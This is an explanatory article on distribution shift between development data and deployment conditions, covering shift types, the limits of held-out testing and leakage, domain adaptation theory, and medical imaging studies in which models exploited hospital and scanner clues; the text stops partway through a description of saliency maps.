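# Distribution shift between development data and deployment conditions as a cause of AI failures

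## What distribution shift is and how it makes a tested model fail

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test an AI system and the data it receives in use. In the winter of 2023–24, a Google system for reading mammograms ran silently alongside the staff of two London breast-screening services. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, who report these results in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), had set the cut-off for flagging using data from 2016. They believe that newer machines and a different mix of cases had since made it too sensitive.

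### From development data to release

The developers of such a system start from a large set of examples, each pairing an input x (a scan, a camera frame, a typed question) with its correct answer y. Training is a search through a family of functions for the one, f, whose outputs f(x) lie closest to the correct answers on average. "Closest" needs a measure, the loss L. A common choice, which Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, use as their example, is the squared difference (y − f(x))². Training therefore makes this average small:

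(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), taken over the n examples in hand.

A hospital wants a model with a small expected loss on its future patients, but nobody can compute that loss in advance. A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training examples so closely that its error on them is far lower than its error on new cases. Developers therefore hold some examples back, usually at random, and measure the error on those. When the split is random, the training and test examples come from the same population, so the measured error is a fair estimate of the error on further cases from that population.

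Once the developers release the model, the estimate holds for real users only if they, too, resemble fresh draws from the development data. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, point out that textbook methods assume this. Safety engineers call it the "closed-world assumption", according to Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Randomly splitting the development data cannot test the assumption, because both parts share whatever is peculiar about the source. A larger dataset from the same source doesn't help either, as Dockès and colleagues stress, because it gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population.

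Some notation makes this exact. Write P_dev(x, y) for the probability of drawing input x together with correct answer y from the development data, and P_dep(x, y) for the same probability under deployment conditions. Distribution shift means

P_dev(x, y) ≠ P_dep(x, y).

The held-out test estimates the average loss under P_dev, but users experience the average loss under P_dep. Theorists have derived bounds on how far apart the two can be. Any difference between the two distributions counts as shift. Hospitals treat different patients, and roads look different in January than in July, so some shift is nearly always present, and most of the work is finding out which differences matter.

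### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and answers y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y). Here P(x) is the mix of inputs, P(y) is how common each answer is, P(y | x) is the chance of each answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs for a given answer. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but P(y | x), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but a person with given habits has the same risk as before. Hodge and colleagues describe a vision model for road vehicles that is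 trained on daytime images and used at night. A chatbot would face a similar shift if its developers tested it on tidy exam questions and the public then typed misspelt fragments that had the same correct answers.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. For example, a disease may be rarer at a new clinic but look the same in those who have it. A detector of children crossing the road, tuned on term-time footage from outside schools, would face label shift in the holidays, when fewer children cross. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and used where only 10% is. A chatbot that separates emergencies from other messages would also face label shift if half its test messages were emergencies but few were in deployment.

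Concept shift means that P(y | x) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. A self-driving car tuned where the law allows a right turn at a red light must wait at an identical light where the law forbids it. A chatbot asked who holds a public office should answer the same question differently after the handover. The type of shift depends partly on what the developers chose to record. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that was trained to predict the risk of death from COVID-19 before vaccines existed and would badly overestimate it afterwards. If the patient's record leaves out vaccination, the same record now goes with a lower risk, which is concept shift. If the record includes vaccination, much of the change is in the mix of inputs, because the development data held no vaccinated patients.

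The type of shift also depends on whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) limits covariate shift to problems where the inputs determine the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud. It reserves label shift, which it calls prior probability shift, for problems where the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces its symptoms. Its strict definition of concept shift requires the relationship between inputs and answers to change while the distribution of the cause stays the same. It sets aside cases where both change as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require the distribution of the cause to stay the same, which seems wise because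 several things tend to change together in real deployments.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, and the 2009 book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop, introduced "dataset shift" as the general term. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their review because researchers were using the terms inconsistently. They found at least six names for the general problem and contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one from an earlier paper by a member of their own group.

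### A worked example: the same test in two clinics

Label shift can ruin a model's usefulness without altering the model at all. Take a test with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of those who do not). Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease. With prevalence π,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

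In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 300 who are ill and 700 who are not. The test flags 90% of the ill patients (270) and 10% of the others (70), so 270 of 340 flags are right, or 79%. In a general clinic where only 3% have the disease, the same rates produce 27 correct flags among 30 ill patients and 97 false ones among the other 970, so only 27 of 124 flags are right, or about 22%. A doctor who trusted flags at the second clinic because they were usually right at the first would be wrong nearly four times out of five.

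Anyone who knows the new prevalence can use Bayes' rule to correct the model's predictions, by multiplying the odds it gives each patient by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. Here that ratio is (3/97) ÷ (30/70), or about 0.072. A predicted risk of 50% in the specialist clinic therefore becomes about 7% in the general one.

The example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, as teaching texts usually do, but in practice both can vary with the patients being tested. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a procedure developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used for screening in primary care. A meta-analysis of 96 studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound models for assessment of ovarian tumors*, found that cancer prevalence affected both figures. For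 one common risk index, sensitivity was 65.2% and specificity 94.8% where prevalence was low, compared with 70.6% and 89.9% where it was high, though the low-prevalence figures come from only five studies. In the worked example, lower sensitivity and higher specificity would probably raise the share of flagged people who are sick somewhat above 22% and leave more sick people unflagged.

### Ranking and calibration

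Developers often summarise a model's test results with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

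AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. One summary of calibration is the calibration slope, which should ideally be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The slope does not detect risks that are too low for all patients, so Van Calster and colleagues also compare the number of observed cases with the number predicted. They tested ADNEX, which was built on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. AUROC was high at 0.91 and the slope was fairly close to ideal at 0.93, but there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted.

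Pure label shift cannot change AUROC, because the measure compares one sick person with one healthy person at a time, regardless of how many there are of each. AUROC also held steady in the London mammography trial, where Kelly and colleagues found a value of 0.98 both in the older data and in live use. The system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before, but its cut-off was no longer in the right place, which monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed.

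### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

Other failures do damage the ranking, and shortcuts are a common cause. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the development data but has no stable connection with it. Training lowers the average loss by using any regularity in the examples, including accidental ones. If the dogs in a set of photographs sit on grass, grass helps to predict "dog", and the model may then fail on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, an example from Tamang and colleagues. In cancer imaging, common shortcuts are scanner artefacts and metadata embedded in the image, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

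Suppose most of the cancer images in a dataset came from one hospital's scanner, which leaves a faint visual signature. That signature predicts cancer in the training examples and equally well in a random held-out split of the same data, so a model that relies on it gets a higher test score. At a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody, the signature is useless or misleading, and accuracy falls to the level the model can reach from what it learned about the disease itself.

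An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the development data. Tamang and colleagues describe a classifier trained only to label cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. Unless it has a built-in way to decline, it must label the fox as one or the other. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. They distinguish this from a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. The car was meant to handle that sign, but the model may never have learned it. Distribution shift can also occur without out-of-distribution inputs. In the two-clinic example, every patient in the general clinic could look just like some patient in the specialist clinic.

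Unfamiliar inputs can still reduce a model's accuracy. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 skin-lesion competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) dropped from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses absent from training were especially hard. The two image sets differed in several ways, so the missing diagnoses account for only part of the drop.

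### When a shift becomes a failure

Many shifts do no harm. Storkey argues that if a model has P(y | x) right everywhere, a change in P(x) makes no difference to its predictions. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line and a curve to data from a curved relation. The line is adequate within the range of the data but goes wrong beyond it, where the curve still works. They found a similar pattern when predicting who smoked among participants in the UK Biobank health study. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people than models trained on older people did, but a flexible model beat a linear one with or without the age shift. They conclude that simpler models are not safer under shift. That seems right for this sort of covariate shift, though a flexible model may also be more able to learn shortcuts.

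For a shift to cause harm, the model has to depend on whatever changed, the change has to go unnoticed, and somebody has to act on the output. (Software faults and misuse can make a tested system fail too, and telling them apart from shift takes evidence of its own.)

How much a model depends on what has changed varies widely. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicted death within two weeks for 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, monitoring detected no shift. When another hospital changed how many tests it ran for BNP, a marker of heart strain, AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. Models built in academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models built in community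 hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. The difference between the two kinds of hospital is the same in both directions, so its size alone cannot predict how much performance will fall.

Whether anyone notices a shift depends partly on how suddenly it happens. A new scanner or laboratory assay changes the data overnight and leaves a visible step in the records. Gradual change, which Subasri and colleagues call drift, is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation. It also matters whether the model is being used in a new place or at a later time. A new hospital differs from the old one from the first day, so its staff can test the model on their own past patients before they use it. Data from a later time do not exist when the model is released, so only monitoring can find the change. The London trial tested the model at a later time, since both services had supplied data to the earlier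 study. Equipment and practice there may have changed gradually over the years, but because the cut-off dated from 2016, the model was exposed to the whole accumulated difference at once.

Kelly and colleagues noticed the problem after about two weeks. They could not yet check the system's accuracy, because follow-up on the women takes months or years, so they monitored the share it flagged and aimed to keep that within two percentage points of the first human reader's rate. The system's rate still varied widely from week to week. After they reset the cut-off, the first human reader's rate was 4.7% at both services, while the system flagged 6.7% at the first, just inside the target, and 10% at the second. One correction based on two weeks of data was not enough at the second service, apparently partly because the human readers had also begun recalling fewer women. Patients' care was unaffected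 because the trial was observational and the system's flags had no influence on whom the services recalled.

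## What theory says a held-out test can and cannot show

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training data and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A theorem supports this practice, but only under strict conditions that developers can violate without noticing.

### The guarantee

Take a finished model and n test cases that are independent draws from P_dev. Let e be the model's true error rate under P_dev, and ê the share of the test cases it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how often the two can lie far apart:

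P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases, t is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. The inequality holds however the model works, for a neural network with billions of parameters as well as for a straight line. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a figure of roughly 15,000 cases for a one-point margin, but that covers errors in one direction only.

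The developers must also finalize the model before they look at the test results. A team can test 20 models if it finalized all of them in advance, because the margin of error that covers the whole group is still only 1.8 points. But a team that sees a disappointing score will usually change the model and test again on the same cases. The new model then depends on the test set, as Dive into Deep Learning explains, and those cases are no longer a fresh sample for it. In theory, reusing a test set this way can make scores very misleading, though the textbook suggests that the worst case may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice.

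Every probability in the inequality refers to P_dev, and P_dep appears nowhere in it.

### Leakage between the two halves

Developers can easily make a test set depend on the training data by accident. Suppose each patient in a collection has four X-rays, and the developers randomly assign 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. For any test image, the chance that the patient's other three images are all in the test set too is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so about 99% of the test images show a patient who also appears in the training data. A model that recognises the shape of a patient's ribs can repeat the diagnosis given with the training images. If it is right about every patient in the training data and about 80% of new ones, its test accuracy will be 99.8%.

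Statisticians call it leakage when a model gets information in training that it would not have in use. A driving dataset leaks when video frames a fraction of a second apart are divided between the training and test sets, and a chatbot's test leaks when the questions appear in its training text. A single column of data can also cause leakage, such as a list of prescriptions that doctors wrote after making the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

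Leakage differs from distribution shift because it makes the test score wrong for P_dev itself. Even if the hospital's next patients come from exactly the same population as before, accuracy will drop from 99.8% to 80%. Someone who saw only this drop could easily blame shift. Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split, which makes the score a fair estimate for new patients at the same hospital, but not necessarily for patients elsewhere.

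### Rare scenes

Even a properly held-out test can miss rare events when deployment conditions match the development data. Suppose a self-driving car encounters a mattress lying across two lanes once per 100,000 miles on average. The chance that 100,000 test miles include no such encounter is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. Developers need about 300,000 test miles for a 95% chance of at least one encounter.

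One missing scene may not matter much, but roads have a long tail of situations that are each rare and together common. If there are 1,000 kinds of scene as rare as the mattress, about 368 of them will be missing from the test. A car on the same roads will meet one of the missing kinds roughly every 272 miles. Failing at any single kind barely changes average accuracy. If each test case is one mile, a car that fails at every mattress scores only a thousandth of a percentage point lower.

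Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If F is the chance of a death per mile, a car has probability (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without one. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, the developers therefore need

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

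miles without a death. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, n comes to 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion. Injuries and crashes are common enough to be more tractable: matching the human rates of reported injuries and crashes would take 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles without a single one.

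A larger fleet would finish sooner (1,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in 15 months), but the number of miles required would stay the same. In a December 2025 mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked the calculation with colleagues objects that it starts from total ignorance. Nobody would put a car on the road without good prior reasons to think it safe, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. The objection seems fair, but the same researcher says strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after the test depends heavily on confidence before it.

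Distribution shift makes the problem worse because the formula assumes that every mile is sampled from the same distribution of conditions and driven by the same software. If the fleet drove its 275 million miles in dry suburbs, the results apply only to dry suburbs, and after a software update they may not apply even there.

### A marker that outscores the disease

Leakage and rare events leave a test with too little information, but a shortcut can make even a sound test favour the wrong model. Imagine scans that contain two clues to a disease. The first is a true sign, such as a shadow on the lung, which gives the right answer in 90% of cases everywhere. The second is a mark that one ward's scanner prints in the corner of its images. That ward treats the sickest patients, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of development cases. At the hospital that later uses the model, the mark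 is unrelated to illness and agrees with the diagnosis in 50% of cases. For simplicity, suppose that half the patients at each place are ill and that the two clues go wrong independently, equally often in the sick and the healthy.

| Per 1,000 patients | Development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and sign both right | 855 | 450 |
| Only the marker right | 95 | 50 |
| Only the sign right | 45 | 450 |
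| Both wrong | 5 | 50 |

On a random held-out split, a model that follows the marker scores 95% and one that follows the sign scores 90%. Developers who choose by score will release the marker model, which does no better than a coin toss after release. Giving one model both clues does not help, because when they disagree in the development data, the marker is right 95 times out of 140. The most accurate policy on that data is therefore to always follow the marker.

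*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states a general version of this as a theorem and cites hospital watermarks on chest X-rays as a real case. By the theorem, a model that uses shortcuts does worse at some other site, while one that relies only on features with a constant relation to the answer keeps the same error everywhere. Much of this follows from the definitions, and the theorem concerns the worst possible site, which a given hospital may not resemble. It does point to training and comparing models on labelled data from several sites as a remedy. In the example, 100 labelled cases from the new hospital would be plenty to distinguish the sign from the marker, since the sign would get about 90 right and the marker about 50.

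### A bound on error in a new place

Can theory limit the damage when no such labels exist? The best-known attempt comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model f in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers on the same inputs, they proved that

err_dep(f) ≤ err_dev(f) + ½d + λ.

The first term on the right, err_dev(f), is the error under P_dev, which a held-out test estimates well.

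The term ½d measures the distance between development and deployment inputs, based on disagreements between models in this family. Any two models in the family disagree on some share of the development inputs and some share of the deployment inputs. The largest gap between those two shares, over all possible pairs of models, is ½d. Computing it doesn't require correct answers. In practice, researchers approximate this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell development inputs from deployment inputs. A more accurate classifier indicates a larger distance.

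The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of development error and deployment error that any single model in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family does well on both, and training on development data cannot be expected to produce a good model for deployment. Calculating λ requires correct answers for deployment data, which the developers lack.

We can calculate each term for the marker example if the family contains only the two models. They disagree on 14% of development scans and 50% of deployment scans, so ½d is the difference, 36 points. The sign-following model has the lower total error, 10% on each set of scans, so λ is 20 points. For the marker-following model, the bound is 5 + 36 + 20 = 61%, and the true deployment error is 50%. For the sign-following model, the bound is 10 + 36 + 20 = 66%, and the true deployment error is 10%. The bound holds for both models, but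 it is lower for the one that does worse in deployment. It always ranks models by their development error, because ½d and λ are the same for the whole family.

The bound is also loose. When developers estimate ½d from samples, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error, which grows with the family's VC dimension (the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way). For a linear model with nine inputs and 100,000 unlabelled cases from each place, this term adds 20 percentage points. For a large neural network, the bound would normally exceed 100%, so it would not rule out any error rate.

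Later theorists have done more to refine the distance than to remove the unknown term. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates 24 groups of such bounds, 16 of which contain a term that nobody can estimate. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states that the usual practice with its own version of the term is to assume it is low and neglect it.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle it

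In the example, a hospital with unlabelled scans could see that the marker and the sign now disagree half the time, up from 14%, so it would know that something had changed. But it would see exactly the same scans, in the same proportions, whether the marker had become worthless or the marker was still 95% accurate and the sign had become worthless. The hospital would need to drop the marker in the first case and the sign in the second, but it cannot work out which case it is in from unlabelled scans alone, however many it has and whatever mathematical method it uses.

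*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a result of this kind for models that return a set of candidate answers. A model can always include the correct answer by listing every possible answer, so a guarantee is useful only if the sets are also small. Without new labels, developers can guarantee small sets that are reliable for each class only if they assume something about how answers relate to inputs in deployment.

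The right assumption about what has changed can make new labels unnecessary. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 12.4% of patients at a new clinic. If only the prevalence has changed, the new prevalence must be (0.124 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 3%, and the clinic can correct its predictions without any new diagnoses. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) sets out conditions under which a similar recovery works for a wider class of shifts. However, the clinic cannot tell from the flag rate whether the assumption is true, because the test would also flag 12.4% of patients if 30% were ill and sensitivity had fallen to 18%, with specificity unchanged.

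Researchers still try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, mostly with rules of thumb based on a model's confidence or on how far several models agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that these methods rely entirely on the model under evaluation, whose outputs become biased under shift. Its method adds a second, more general model. This may well work better on average, but it depends on the second model staying accurate under the same shift.

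### Equal scores, different models

In the marker example, the better model for deployment had the lower score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where the scores are nearly equal. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with nearly the same held-out performance. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that start the training, then determine which of those models the developers get.

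One of their illustrations is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day whether β = 0.3 and D = 10 or β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs of values fit data from the first weeks equally well, yet in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%.

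D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The ordinary score was little help in predicting which of the 50 would do best on corrupted images, and doing well on one kind of corruption did not predict doing well on another. They saw a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and two that were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed markedly in calibration on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, but chance would not readily explain the extra variation.

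A hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, had similar accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These results show that held-out scores can't be used to choose among such models, but not that the choice explains most failures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 image classifiers averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. All of them did badly, and picking the best would have gained almost nothing. Changing the seed produces only a few of the possible models, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, so the true range may be wider. They recommend stress tests, which check a model on deliberately altered or selected inputs. A stress test can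 distinguish models with equal held-out scores, but only for the changes its designers thought of.

### Which shifts will occur

These results can sometimes bound the harm from a given shift, but none can predict which shifts will occur or how large they will be. Developers need inputs from deployment to estimate ½d, and those inputs do not yet exist for next year's patients.

D'Amour and colleagues studied a type of neural network simple enough to analyse exactly. For any one trained network, they could construct a small shift in the inputs that tripled its error while barely affecting another network with the same held-out score. The direction of the harmful shift depended on the random numbers used in training. Their proof shows that such a direction exists, but not whether a hospital's next scanner will shift its images that way. Similarly, no theorem could have predicted which of the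 Toronto hospitals' changes in blood testing would do harm. Estimating how much accuracy models usually lose requires testing them on later patients and at other sites.

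## Experiments on medical images: hospital and scanner clues used in place of disease

Real medical images carry marks that work like the invented scanner mark in the marker example. Hospitals keep large archives of images, often with records of the machine and department each came from, so researchers can test whether a model depends on these marks. Experiments published between 2018 and 2021 showed that models can depend on them. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found similar traces in much larger models.

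### How an image carries traces of its origin

Radiographers place a small metal letter in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals differ in the style and position of these laterality markers. Machines from different manufacturers process the raw signal differently, and archives differ in how they compress and store the images. When a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department, staff bring a portable machine to the bedside, which changes the angle of the image and the position of the shoulders.

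Pathologists, who examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope, have a similar problem with colour. Laboratories stain the tissue to make the cells visible, and their dye recipes vary. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares samples of the same kind of tissue from different centres. In one widely used collection, the images from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

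Scanner clues help a model predict disease only when different scanners see different mixes of patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports such a difference within Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of X-rays from the inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The wards used portable Konica Minolta scanners, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. A neural network trained to tell the two departments apart was right on all 6,254 test images. A model built for a single hospital can therefore still learn this kind of shortcut.

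### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, and for 95.6% of those from Indiana. Laterality markers helped the model identify the source, but it could also do so without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

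Knowing which hospital an image came from helps a lot in predicting pneumonia when prevalence differs this much. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the two larger collections but only 20% of the other images. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image without using what the images show. Given a random pair of one pneumonia image and one other image, it ranks the pair correctly about 73% of the time and ties about 25% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

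A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, which means that much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. On images from Indiana it scored 0.815. Networks trained at one hospital also did worse at the other. The Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images, and the NIH model fell from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images.

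These drops could have many causes, so the researchers ran an experiment that varied only how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. The second column below gives the AUROC that ranking patients by hospital alone would achieve, calculated from the prevalence at each hospital. The last two columns give the networks' measured scores.

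| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Same two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the larger the gap between that score and its score on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the gap nearly disappeared. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the differences among its scores in the last column are uncertain, but the gap between the last two columns was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

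Some of the accuracy lost between hospitals may be due to concept shift, because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. Concept shift can't easily explain the pattern in the table, though, because the labelling rules didn't change across the five sets.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

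If a network can identify the hospital from an image, the image contains that information, but a disease model may not use it. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), a team that included several of the same researchers, tested whether disease models do in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, their models could predict the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79. For fracture, the AUROC was 0.78. A model that used only records such as the scanner and the order's priority, without the image, predicted fracture better, with an AUROC of 0.89.

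The researchers then retested the model on the 207 test images with fractures and a comparison group of about the same size, drawn from the test images without fractures. When they chose the comparison images at random, the AUROC was 0.77, so shrinking the test set had made no difference. When they matched the groups on age and sex, it was 0.76. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls to the matching lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). At that point fractures were no more likely on one scanner or in one kind of patient than another, and the model did about as well as random guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

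Matching on age and sex, which are often the only details that public image collections provide, would have missed the problem completely.

The model was fairly crude, and a better one might have passed the test. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, which may have erased many fracture lines and left the model little to use except signs of which scanner took the image. They ran the same matching test on a hip fracture model from Adelaide by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.99 with and without matching. In the 2018 preprint of their paper, Badgeley and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Adelaide patients, who all came through the emergency department, and partly to the Adelaide model, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Adelaide records also contained fewer variables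 to match on, so that test was less demanding.

These shortcuts can mislead a doctor even where they remain valid. A radiologist who sees a high score for an elderly patient who has just fallen may treat the score and the fall as separate pieces of evidence, even though the score partly reflects the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient details as if the two were independent. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, a small loss that the radiologist would have no way to see.

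### COVID-19 and altered images

In 2020 many groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Positive images were scarce, so developers typically took them from one source and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a dataset the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, journal version 2021). It combined 408 positive X-rays from websites and figures in scientific papers with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. Any feature that differed between the two sources could therefore be used to tell positive from negative images.

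DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks had an average AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half their advantage over chance. They then trained new networks on the Spanish images, expecting less trouble because the positives and negatives came from one region. The AUROC of those networks fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only against cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The latter result makes it less likely that the drop occurred simply because the two datasets defined a positive case differently.

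To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. Their method compares the X-ray x with a comparison image x′, drawn at random from the negative training images. With α as a random number between 0 and 1, the importance of pixel i is the average

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

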